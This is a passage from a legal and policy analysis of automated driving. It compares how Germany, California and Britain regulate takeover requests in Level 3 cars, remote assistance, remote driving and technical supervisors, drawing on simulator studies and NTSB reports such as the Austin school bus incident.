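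The British boundary is clearer than the German one and fairer to a person instructed by law not to watch. Its drawback is that nobody in the car has a duty under these provisions to act on a danger the system has missed, even if they see it. Most people would act anyway to save themselves, so the drawback is probably small.

### How quickly people take over

Both countries assume that people who have stopped watching the road can start driving again within a fairly short time. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly in simulators.

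In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers use an automated system at motorway speed while either monitoring it or reading. The system prompted them to take over, with no emergency and no deadline. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds for those reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

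Under Regulation 157, at least half of the readers would not have taken over by the time the warning grew stronger at four seconds, though most would have been driving before the ten seconds were up. The slowest participant would probably have found the car already stopped. The comparison is rough, because a vibrating seat might have made that person respond sooner, but it shows that a median reveals little about the people a safety rule most needs to cover.

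Studies often report much shorter times. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that the mean of the group averages was about 2.7 seconds, although the slowest group averaged nearly 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were doing a visual task or holding a device, and age had no consistent effect.

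Urgency explains part of the gap between the two sets of results. Somebody who sees an obstacle ahead grabs the wheel sooner than somebody who is only asked to take over. The short times therefore show how quickly people can act under pressure, and are a poor guide to how long they take when they see no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also found that longer average times went with a wider spread. A manufacturer that designs for the average will therefore leave the most people without enough time in the conditions where takeovers are slow.

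The effect of handheld devices points to a gap in Regulation 157. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must switch off films and games on its own screens, but it can't do the same for a phone or a book. The British ban on phones fills part of that gap, but a driver who is reading a book can still be slow to put it down.

Drivers also need time to regain steady control after taking the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. In one condition, the automation switched off at a fixed, predictable time, and in the other, after the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers in the predictable condition watched the road more steadily and, after about ten seconds, steered more steadily.

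This is a problem for the availability check. When the car issues a request because the driver shows too few signs of being available, the driver is likely to be unready and had no reason to expect the request. The request is hard to avoid, but ten seconds may be ample for a planned motorway exit and leave less margin here.

Simulator results could be wrong in either direction. Participants know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, which probably makes them faster than a commuter an hour into a film. They also know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower or more careless. The exact times are less reliable than the broader pattern, which is that takeover times vary widely and drivers get their hands back on the wheel before they regain good control.

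### If nobody responds, or somebody responds badly

Manufacturers and regulators respond to these results by arguing that safety should not depend on a prompt takeover. Regulation 157 requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, and to keep driving while it waits for the person. If nobody responds, the car stops itself. The motoring federation FIA similarly argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

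This is a good answer when the driver is asleep, ill or slow to respond. If the driver misses the request to take over, the car stops on the motorway, which is risky but far better than continuing with nobody driving.

The handover procedure works less well for a driver who responds quickly and badly. For example, a startled person might grab the wheel five seconds after a request, look at the road and turn too sharply away from a row of traffic cones. The car hands over because it has confirmed that they are attentive. If they had done nothing, the car would have kept driving for at least another five seconds and then stopped. Regulation 157 softens the change by letting the car fade out its steering support gradually and requiring emergency braking to stay active, but it doesn't require the car to check whether the person is coping after taking over.

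The reply also works only if the system detects that it needs help. If it misreads the road and detects nothing wrong, it issues no takeover request, so no countdown starts and nothing triggers a stop. Germany requires the driver to notice obvious problems, which covers a few of these cases. In the rest, the only protection is the quality of the system, so the manufacturer's testing matters more than the number of seconds allowed for a takeover.

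Severe faults are a further weakness, because Regulation 157 allows that the system may then no longer meet its requirements, and requires it only to aim for a safe handover. The person may therefore get the least time and help from the car when their takeover matters most.

A manufacturer could close most of these gaps by building a car that handles every failure without the person in the seat, but that car would be close to Level 4 and have much of the cost. The person would then mainly save everyone the inconvenience of a stop. This makes Level 3 hard to sell, since the buyer pays for expensive backup equipment and still can't sleep during the drive.

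### Level 3 cars on the market

German buyers could choose between two Level 3 systems until 2026. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the electric EQS in 2022 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series, which cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMWBLOG reports that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

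BMW dropped the system from the revised 7 Series in spring 2026, and Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class. S&P Global (2026) expected the revised EQS to lose it as well. Since heise online knew of no other cars with the option, probably no new Level 3 model is on sale in Germany as of December 2026, apart from any remaining stock. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

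BMW and Mercedes gave commercial reasons. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) acknowledges that the price and narrow operating conditions kept the BMW system a novelty, but adds that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". These explanations overlap, because S&P Global reports that the system regularly deactivated, and each time a driver who had just settled into something else had to take over again.

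Both companies are now concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems. These remove the takeover request but rely on the driver's continuous attention, which is hard to sustain when the car does nearly everything. Mercedes is still pursuing Level 3 and told WardsAuto that it is developing a version for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the limit in Regulation 157.

Much of the road testing has moved to China. Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes* reports that BYD has a licence to test Level 3 cars there at up to 120 km/h, but that a BYD manager could not imagine a market launch before about 2028. Volkswagen began tests on public roads in Hefei in October 2026 and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).

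## Remote assistance and remote driving told apart

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so when it gets stuck, it contacts a person elsewhere. That person might answer a question about the scene or steer the car remotely. California's 2018 rules used one term, "remote operator," for both jobs. A remote operator could either perform the driving task or cause the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). The 2026 rules separate the two jobs and place much heavier requirements on remote driving.

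### California's definitions and J3016

Under the California DMV rules, a remote assistant is a natural person who:

- is not in the driver's seat;
- can give the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts the driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition;
- can give the vehicle revised goals or tasks;
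- does not drive it remotely.

A remote driver is a natural person outside the driver's seat who performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. The driving task includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

An engineer who walks beside a car and steers it with a handheld controller is a remote driver, because "remote" doesn't have to mean far away. The words "natural person" exclude software, so neither definition would cover an AI model in a data centre that answered requests for help from a company's cars.

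J3016 also defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle, when needed, so that it can continue its trip. Its definition of remote driving is almost the same as California's. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department amended both of its definitions after companies complained that the draft did not match J3016. Some differences remain between the two sets of definitions.

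In J3016, remote assistance may include giving the vehicle new goals. But California's definition joins its elements with "and", so read literally, it excludes somebody who can only answer yes or no. The department is very unlikely to have meant that, because it would exempt the staff with the simplest tools from the training rules.

The April 2025 draft, described in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, let an assistant "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition. Under the adopted text, the assistant alerts the system, and the system makes the decision. The draft also treated anyone able to drive the vehicle remotely as a remote driver, while the adopted text covers only a person who actually drives it remotely. A company can therefore give its assistants a driving tool, and they become remote drivers only when they use it.

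### Who is driving?

Both definitions depend on whether the person performs any part of the driving task in real time or only gives information to a system that still decides what to do. Steering alone makes someone a remote driver, even if the system controls the speed.

Remote assistance is hard to separate from remote driving in California because the state's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects and planning manoeuvres. A remote worker who tells the car that the shape ahead is a parked lorry has classified an object. If the worker then draws a path around the lorry, they have arguably planned a manoeuvre, although the company could call the path a series of waypoints, and choosing waypoints is outside the driving task.

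The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving therefore depends on the words "in real time". One way to apply them is to ask what would happen if the radio link failed just after the person acted. The person was assisting if the car could carry on or stop safely by itself, and driving if it needed their next input to avoid a hazard.

Companies usually add that the system can refuse advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that its system follows a suggestion only when it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The word "advice" in California's rules implies that the car can refuse, but the rules for remote assistants do not expressly require it to check the advice. German law does require a driverless car to check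 a manoeuvre that its supervisor specifies.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a joystick

The companies' replies describe tools across the whole range. Several of the services run outside California, so the table shows how California's definitions would probably apply.

| What the person does | Probable category | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a yes-or-no question about the scene | Assistance | Classifying objects is part of the driving task |
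| Chooses or approves a plan the vehicle proposes | Assistance | Little, if the vehicle checks the plan again before moving |
| Draws a path | Assistance | Planning manoeuvres is part of the driving task |
| Releases a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule | Assistance | California does not say whether an assistant may do this |
| Orders a stop | Assistance if the system does the braking | The definition mentions only an alert |
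| Nudges the vehicle a short distance | Unclear | It depends on who watches for obstacles |
| Steers by joystick at walking pace | Remote driving | None, because the definition has no minimum speed |

Motional's cars stop and send a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's remote agents can also approve choices that take the car outside its normal driving behaviour. Both companies say that the system checks the surroundings again before the car moves.

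Drawing a path takes more judgement, but J3016's examples of assistance include a person supplying a new path around unexpected roadworks. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A person had chosen the path, but the system was still working to prevent collisions.

If a car can get round a fallen tree only by crossing a solid line, someone has to decide whether breaking the rule is justified. Germany gives that decision to the technical supervisor. In California, a remote assistant who suggests the manoeuvre is only advising, because the car carries it out, but the state's definitions do not specify whether the assistant has any authority to excuse the breach. A police officer who saw the car cross the line could still serve a notice on the manufacturer.

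The hardest cases to classify are short movements at very low speed. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car forwards or backwards, and Tesla lists this separately from direct control. If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained human agent can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

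If the automated system watches for obstacles during such a movement and can stop by itself, the remote agent has given it a very small task. But whatever the company calls the tool, the agent is driving the car if they are watching a video feed and the car will hit anything they miss.

Tesla's direct control is easier to classify. Its operators can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla calls this a last resort and says its cars "are not remotely driven under normal operations". That may well be true, but an operator is a remote driver while using the control.

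A remote assistant's advice can matter a great deal even when the assistant isn't driving the car. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb further on. The agent therefore took part in deciding whether to move the car after a collision, a decision that Cruise's software had got wrong in San Francisco.

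### Why companies prefer the lighter label

In California, each remote driver needs a personal permit and a clean driving record. The California DMV had planned to require permits for remote assistants too, partly to monitor their driving records. It dropped the plan after commenters argued that assistants perform neither the driving task nor the fallback. The DMV added that permits would burden companies because assistants change jobs often.

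The label also affects the safety statistics. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out a definition under which a stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilisation if staff have to retrieve the car, or if a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it. The stop does not count if a remote assistant advises the car and it then drives off by itself. A company that classes its nudges as assistance rather than driving can therefore report fewer immobilisations.

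There is presumably also a commercial motive, since passengers and investors might not consider a taxi autonomous if somebody in an office sometimes drives it.

Some of the difference in treatment is justified. An assistant advising a stationary car doesn't need a driver's reflexes, and a half-second delay rarely matters. But a personal permit also lets the state exclude someone who has shown poor judgement, and judgement is the main thing an assistant contributes.

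### What California requires for assistants

Section 227.40 of the rules places its duties on the manufacturer. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them from test vehicles to commercial services. The manufacturer must:

- describe to the department how it assigns requests and how it works out how many assistants it needs at a given time;
- assign each request only to a person it has trained and certified for that type of request;
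- use only people who hold a valid driving licence;
- give assistants the power to immobilise the vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there;
- remove any assistant who no longer qualifies.

Assistants must also obey the police during a traffic stop or inspection and must not make the vehicle move unless an officer directs it.

Certification by type of request is the most useful of these duties. At Waymo, requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and someone who is good at the first may be poor at the second. Training must cover the driving system, the tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The company must also keep a current record of who is certified for what.

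The staffing duty is weaker. A company must explain how it calculates the number of assistants, but this section sets no minimum and no deadline for responding to a car's request for help. It also has no rule on assistants' fatigue, although a company that uses remote drivers must explain how it will prevent their fatigue. Working hours therefore vary between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

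The power to immobilise fits awkwardly with the definition of an assistant, who is supposed to advise a system that makes its own decisions. The power is of little use if the system can decline, so the sensible reading is that the car may refuse advice to go but must obey an order to stop. This is usually safer than the reverse, but the rule specifies a stop in the current path, and an assistant who stopped a car on a railway crossing over a minor problem could cause a fatal collision.

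Section 227.40 does not require an assistant to watch a car that has not requested help. Waymo says that its agents do not monitor cars and return to a common pool after each request. The system therefore has to detect the problem, and it also has to act on whatever advice it gets. The manufacturer answers to the department. An assistant who gives bad advice may be fired, but does not hold a state permit that could be revoked.

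### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the driver behind followed. Four other vehicles had already gone past, and nobody was hurt. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. As of March, the Board had not determined the cause.

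The agent did no driving under any of the definitions. They gave a one-word answer to a stationary car, which is about as little assistance as an agent can give. The car then did something illegal and dangerous that it had been avoiding until it received the answer.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable, especially for advice that a system requests because it is unsure. A system can reject a path that runs through a cyclist its own sensors have detected, but when it is unsure, it has much less to check the answer against. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed, so the request alone does not show how uncertain the car in the incident was.

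The power to refuse advice therefore protects well against advice that contradicts the sensors, but poorly against a wrong answer to a question the sensors have left open. Companies could reduce the risk from wrong answers by requiring stronger evidence for a "no" than for a "yes". A wrong "yes" would have made the car wait a minute opposite a bus that was not loading, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. The car could have waited for a second agent to confirm the "no", or stayed where it was while its cameras still showed something like a stop arm.

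The Board has so far described an assistant's part in only one of Waymo's school bus incidents, the January one, where the assistant answered wrongly, so it would be a mistake to blame assistants for all of them. The Austin school district had reported several incidents since the start of the school year, and federal regulators had opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles over the problem. The Board is also looking into a later case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

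### Assistants working abroad

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company had assistants in the Philippines. Markey had already written to the seven companies to ask where their staff worked. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports his warning that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". On 16 February, Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate, arguing that workers abroad might not understand American signs or traffic law and would not face the consequences of their decisions.

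Waymo replied that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in two Philippine cities. It said that only its US staff handled collisions and other complex events, and that nobody in either country drove the cars. The other six companies use no assistants abroad. Markey published his findings on 31 March and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies had refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

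His office's complaint about delay is the least convincing. Waymo's signals take about 250 milliseconds to reach its overseas assistants and 150 to reach those in the United States. An extra tenth of a second could matter to a remote driver, but it matters very little to an assistant who needs several seconds to look at a picture and answer. The office also acknowledges in its report that no research has established what delay makes assistance dangerous.

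The objection about licences is stronger. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold a local licence, but a test taken in Manila is unlikely to cover what Texas requires of drivers who meet a school bus. California's rules do not solve this, because the department has confirmed to the California Assembly that it accepts foreign licences. Even an American licence is only rough evidence that someone can interpret a scene on a screen. Motional employs a few assistants who have no licence because a disability prevents them from driving, and they may still know the rules well.

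Markey's office asked whether the agent in the Austin case held an American licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so the case gives little support to the argument against overseas staff. It better supports testing every assistant on the specific questions they will have to answer, wherever they work.

How much damage an intruder could do by hijacking a remote centre depends on the centre's tools. "Driver-like control" is too strong a term for what Waymo has described for its Philippine staff, because they cannot steer and the cars are designed to reject unsafe paths. But an intruder could do harm without steering. A false answer to a car's question can send it past a school bus, and anyone with access to the immobilisation function that California requires could stop cars in traffic, perhaps many at once. A centre in Arizona carries the same risk,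 though American police could reach it sooner.

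## Rules for driving a vehicle from a distance

A remote driver steers and brakes from a desk, sees the road on screens and is in no physical danger if the vehicle crashes. The law still gives remote drivers most of the duties of a driver inside the vehicle, and Germany adds several more.

### Why a remote driver counts as a driver

Traffic law relies on a human driver whom the state can test, disqualify or imprison. A police officer can demand a breath sample from a driver but not from software. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives another reason to treat a human as the driver in *Remote Driving* (2023), its advice to the British government. If a person steers while software controls the speed, the car is not driving itself, so nobody would be legally responsible for the driving unless that person counted as the driver.

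English courts have set a very low threshold for what counts as driving. In a case reported in 1983, a drunk man sat in the driving seat and released the parking brake, and the car rolled 30 feet (nine metres). The steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition, but the court held that he was driving. The Law Commission would treat remote drivers the same way, so releasing a brake would count as driving, as would watching the road on a screen in order to intervene at once.

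The drawback is that some of a driver's duties make little sense for someone at a desk. For example, drivers must not use a car with bald tyres or an unsafe load, but a remote driver may have no way to check either.

### The German ordinance

Germany's rules are in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries. Each vehicle needs a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a state authority must approve the area where it will run. The vehicle doesn't need an automated driving system, so a keeper can fit remote-driving equipment to an ordinary car.

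Under section 3(2), the remote driver is the legal driver while they are steering or obliged to steer the vehicle. Somebody who walks away from the desk mid-trip therefore remains the driver. It is less clear what happens when the radio link fails and the remote driver can no longer steer. A court would presumably not hold them to a duty they could not perform, especially as the vehicle must then stop itself.

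A remote driver must:

- work for the keeper under an employment contract;
- be at least 21;
- have held an EU, EEA or Swiss licence for that class of vehicle for at least three years without a break;
- have taken part in the keeper's training;
- have no more than three penalty points;
- sit in Germany, as must the equipment;
- drive only one vehicle at a time, observe the applicable driving and rest times, and carry no dangerous goods.

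The keeper is responsible for most of what the driver can't see. Each day before the vehicle sets off, the keeper must have somebody check its warning lights, cameras and sound transmission. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every six months.

The ordinance is unusually strict about lapses of attention. The driver takes a breath test before starting work, and the desk continuously checks that they are present and attentive. If they leave, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. If their attention lapses, the desk warns them, and the vehicle stops if they don't respond. A Level 3 car can keep driving while it waits for an absent person, but a remotely driven car may have no system that can do this.

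Even an attentive remote driver misses a good deal that a driver in the vehicle would sense. The Law Commission lists depth, acceleration, crosswinds, the slight change in the steering on ice, and the smell of an engine fire. The German ordinance addresses some of these gaps by requiring a forward view 210 degrees wide for cars and vans, sound from around the vehicle that the driver cannot switch off, and controls that help convey brake pressure and steering resistance. The Law Commission also worries that the work may come to feel like a video game. The ordinance's requirements don't remove that risk, because a remote driver still has no physical danger to fear from a crash.

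The rules on training are weaker. *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (Maag, Gary and Neukum, 2025), a study for Germany's federal road research institute, drew on interviews with 19 experts and found hardly any scientific literature on who is fit to drive remotely. It recommended the same minimum age, driving experience and points limit that the ordinance contains. It also recommended a final examination by somebody who had not taken part in the training and a licence that lasted five years at most, but the ordinance has neither. The keeper trains its own employees and regularly checks their driving, so it has a reason to be lenient when it is short of drivers.

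The ordinance is partly an experiment. Each keeper must arrange an independent scientific evaluation of how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers, and of whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. If the keeper fails to carry out this research, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must revoke the permit. The final report on any vehicle registered after November 2027 will be due after the ordinance has expired.

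### The delay rule

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the vehicle carries out their commands later still. Annex 1 of the ordinance adds the two delays together. Picture delay runs from the moment a camera captures an image until the screen at the desk shows it in full. Command delay runs from the signal of a control at the desk until the command reaches the part of the vehicle that steers or brakes. Without extra measures, the total may not exceed 0.2 seconds:

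picture delay + command delay ≤ 0.2 seconds

At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. The driver has no control over that stretch, because the car has already driven it by the time it can respond to what the camera saw. If the delay grows, the driver must slow down until the car again covers only 2.78 metres during the delay:

adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay

The ordinance gives the example of a 0.25-second delay. At 50 km/h the car would travel 3.47 metres in that time, so the driver has to slow to 50 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 40 km/h. This reduces the distance to 2.78 metres, the same as at 50 km/h with a 0.2-second delay. With a 0.3-second delay, the adapted speed would be 50 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 33 km/h.

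A remotely driven car travels a short distance during the signal delay compared with the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A driver who takes a second to react at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres before braking, whether they are in the car or operating it remotely. Braking distance is also shorter at lower speeds, so a car at 40 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds should stop in less distance than one at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

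The desk calculates and displays the adapted speed and alerts the driver when the total passes 0.2 seconds, but the driver has to slow the vehicle, and do so safely in the surrounding traffic. The annex sets no deadline for this.

The first reduction is not necessarily the last. If the delay is still above 0.2 seconds when the car reaches the adapted speed, the calculation starts again from that lower speed. A car that starts at 50 km/h would slow as follows if the delay stayed the same:

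| Delay | First reduction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 40 km/h | 32 km/h | 26 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 0.3 seconds | 33 km/h | 22 km/h | 15 km/h | 10 km/h |

After the second reduction, the car travels less far during the delay than it did at 50 km/h with a good connection, so the rule more than compensates for the delay. A brief disturbance slows the car a little, while a persistently slow connection soon makes the trip pointless. This gives the keeper a good reason to choose areas with good coverage, but a very slow car on a fast road is also a hazard. The formula never reduces the speed to zero, and the annex sets no delay at which the car has to stop, so the driver must judge when to end the trip. They have an emergency stop button for dangerous situations.

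### Is 0.2 seconds the right limit?

The ministry does not explain in the ordinance how it arrived at 0.2 seconds. Two years earlier, the Law Commission had concluded that nobody knew enough to set universal standards for mobile networks or workstations. It preferred that each company show its own arrangements were safe, since a slow delivery pod has much lower requirements than a lorry on a motorway. Companies and other experts interviewed for a British standards report disagreed about whether remote driving needed a 5G network or only good 4G.

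An inspector can check compliance with a fixed limit, and the speed formula makes the limit less arbitrary than a simple cut-off. The limit also affects where remote drivers can work. Waymo's signals take longer than 0.2 seconds to reach its assistants in the Philippines, so a remote driver with that connection would exceed the German limit before any command had travelled back.

A limit on delay alone may also be inadequate, because variation in the delay can impair driving more than the delay itself, according to the Law Commission, which cites a 2010 paper by Davis, Smyth and McDowell on time lag and driving performance. People can presumably learn to steer a little early if the lag is constant, but not if it keeps changing. A connection whose delay swings between 0.05 and 0.19 seconds stays within the German limit and triggers no reduction in speed. The annex requires a robust and reliable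 connection but sets no figure for variation. The keepers will have to store the measured delays for every trip, so their evaluations could show whether the annex needs one.

### When the link fails

A remotely driven vehicle must detect the loss of any data connection it needs for remote driving, and any failure that affects driving. It must then reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. When it reaches the edge of its approved area, either the vehicle or the driver may stop it.

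The ordinance allows the vehicle to do this with simpler technology than a Level 3 car needs. This is the least convincing part of the German scheme, because a minimal risk condition again requires a stop in the safest possible place, and a vehicle that can barely follow its lane will often be unable to get there.

British respondents to the Law Commission's consultation disagreed about the same problem. Trilvee, a company that planned to deliver hire cars remotely, proposed that the car switch on its hazard lights, brake firmly and hold its course. On a left-hand bend, such a car could cross into the oncoming lane. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, thought the backup would in effect have to be an automated driving system. TRL, a transport research company, accepted an emergency stop in slow urban traffic but not on a motorway.

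TRL's distinction seems right, and Germany partly follows it. Germany limits remote driving to 80 km/h and requires lane-keeping assistance on the autobahn. The state authority must check places with doubtful reception, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, and test the vehicle's ability to stop itself under real conditions in the area. After a vehicle has stopped itself, remote driving may resume only once someone has found and fixed the cause, though a person in the vehicle can drive it away.

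### California's permits

California focuses more on checking the individual driver. Every remote driver needs a personal permit, and Section 227.38 of the California DMV rules sets the conditions for it. The manufacturer must also train and certify each driver for their assigned tasks, as it must for remote assistants.

| Subject | Germany | California, section 227.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the person | By the keeper, after training | Permit from the department, plus certification by the manufacturer |
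| Driving record | No more than three points | No more than one point; not at fault in a crash that injured or killed somebody; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Relationship to the company | Employee of the keeper | Employee, contractor or other designee of the manufacturer |
| Location | Germany | No rule |
| Vehicles at one time | One | No rule |
| Delay | 0.2 seconds, then lower speeds | No limit |

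The two points systems differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. California and Germany both require three years with a valid licence. California also enrols remote drivers in a scheme that alerts the manufacturer to changes in their driving records, whereas remote drivers in Germany must report such changes to the vehicle's keeper themselves.

California requires every manufacturer with remote drivers to provide a fatigue assessment, and it has stricter rules for lorries of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Their remote drivers must meet commercial licensing standards, keep to the same limits on working hours as a driver in the cab, and undergo drug and alcohol testing. A manufacturer must immediately remove a lorry driver who breaks the testing rules, and the driver can return only after completing the federal return-to-duty process. These rules are easy to justify, since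 a 36-tonne lorry does the same damage whether its driver is remote or in the cab. A person driving robotaxis remotely for a whole shift can get just as tired, but for them the state relies on the manufacturer's own plan.

The lack of a delay limit is a more serious gap. A manufacturer must state in its safety case the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote *assistant*, and explain how testing shows that the operation can tolerate it. Read literally, this requirement does not cover remote drivers, for whom delay matters far more. The department could still ask about their delay, because a manufacturer must describe what happens when the communication link deteriorates, but it has no limit to enforce.

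### The British proposals

Britain has no rules in force specifically for remote driving. The Law Commission's *Remote driving*, a summary page for the project, describes it as a legal grey area, neither prohibited nor expressly allowed. The Law Commission proposed to regulate it in two steps. At first, the government would ban remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver was in the vehicle or the company had obtained a special order. Later, Parliament would create a licence for companies that use remote drivers and make it an offence to drive a vehicle in Britain remotely from abroad. Exceptions to the offence would depend on agreements with other countries that made enforcement possible.

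The most useful proposal would give a remote driver working for a licensed company a defence if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. Those circumstances include any poor signal or badly designed desk the driver had to work with.

In one of the Law Commission's examples, the link fails on a left-hand bend and the car's backup software takes it across the white line. The connection returns, but another vehicle hits the car before the remote driver can steer back. On the face of it, the remote driver is guilty of dangerous driving, though they may have had no chance to prevent the crash. With the defence, they would probably escape conviction, and the regulator would investigate the company that chose the software and the network.

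The defence would not protect a driver who ignored a clear warning on the screen. It would not protect the company either, which could still be prosecuted for using a vehicle with bald tyres even if the remote driver could not have known about them. This is fairer than holding the driver responsible for everything, and it gives the company a reason to check the tyres, which it is able to replace.

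The government has been slow to respond. According to the Law Commission's *Remote driving review*, Jesse Norman, then transport minister, promised that his department would "carefully consider" the recommendations. In August 2026 the project page still said that the government would decide whether to accept them. The page may be out of date, but it shows no formal response after more than three years.

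### Can remote driving grow under the German rules?

A company that wants to run a large fleet could reasonably object to the German conditions. It needs a permit for every vehicle, an approved area, frequent inspections and a research project. It also needs a remote driver for every moving vehicle, so it pays all the labour costs of ordinary driving plus the cost of the equipment.

The last complaint doesn't account for the driver's return trip, which is where the savings come from. Somebody who delivers a hire car today has to travel back afterwards, but a remote driver can park one car and start driving another across the city a few minutes later, without handling two at once. Vay, a German company, has built its service around such deliveries, and in December 2022 Hamburg allowed it to run trials in part of the city without a safety driver on board. The paperwork is also a little lighter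 than it looks, because one application can cover any number of identical vehicles.

A person driving two cars at once could not watch both roads, which would defeat the purpose of treating them as a driver. Many critics object to remotely driving even one car. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, told the Law Commission that they did not support remote driving of conventional cars, which the German ordinance permits. There is so little evidence on either side that it is reasonable to start with strict conditions that expire in 2030 and to collect data in the meantime.

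The employment condition is harder to defend. It prevents a specialist centre from driving cars for several hire companies unless it becomes the keeper of those cars. The aim is presumably to make one company responsible for both the vehicle and the driver. The British proposal would achieve much the same by licensing the organisation that employs the remote drivers and making it responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Germany could adopt that model when it replaces the ordinance, without relaxing the limits on delay, speed or the number of vehicles.

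## Technical supervisors who are on call but need not watch

Germany created the role of technical supervisor for Level 4 vehicles in 2021. A supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles and doesn't have to watch any of them, whereas a remote driver has one vehicle and must watch the road throughout the trip. Section 1d(3) of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive in its approved area without a driver intervening or the supervisor constantly monitoring it, so most of the supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

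According to the explanatory memorandum to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), a supervisor must be ready at any time to deactivate a vehicle or release a manoeuvre. One supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles if they can still perform their duties for each, but the memorandum gives no maximum.

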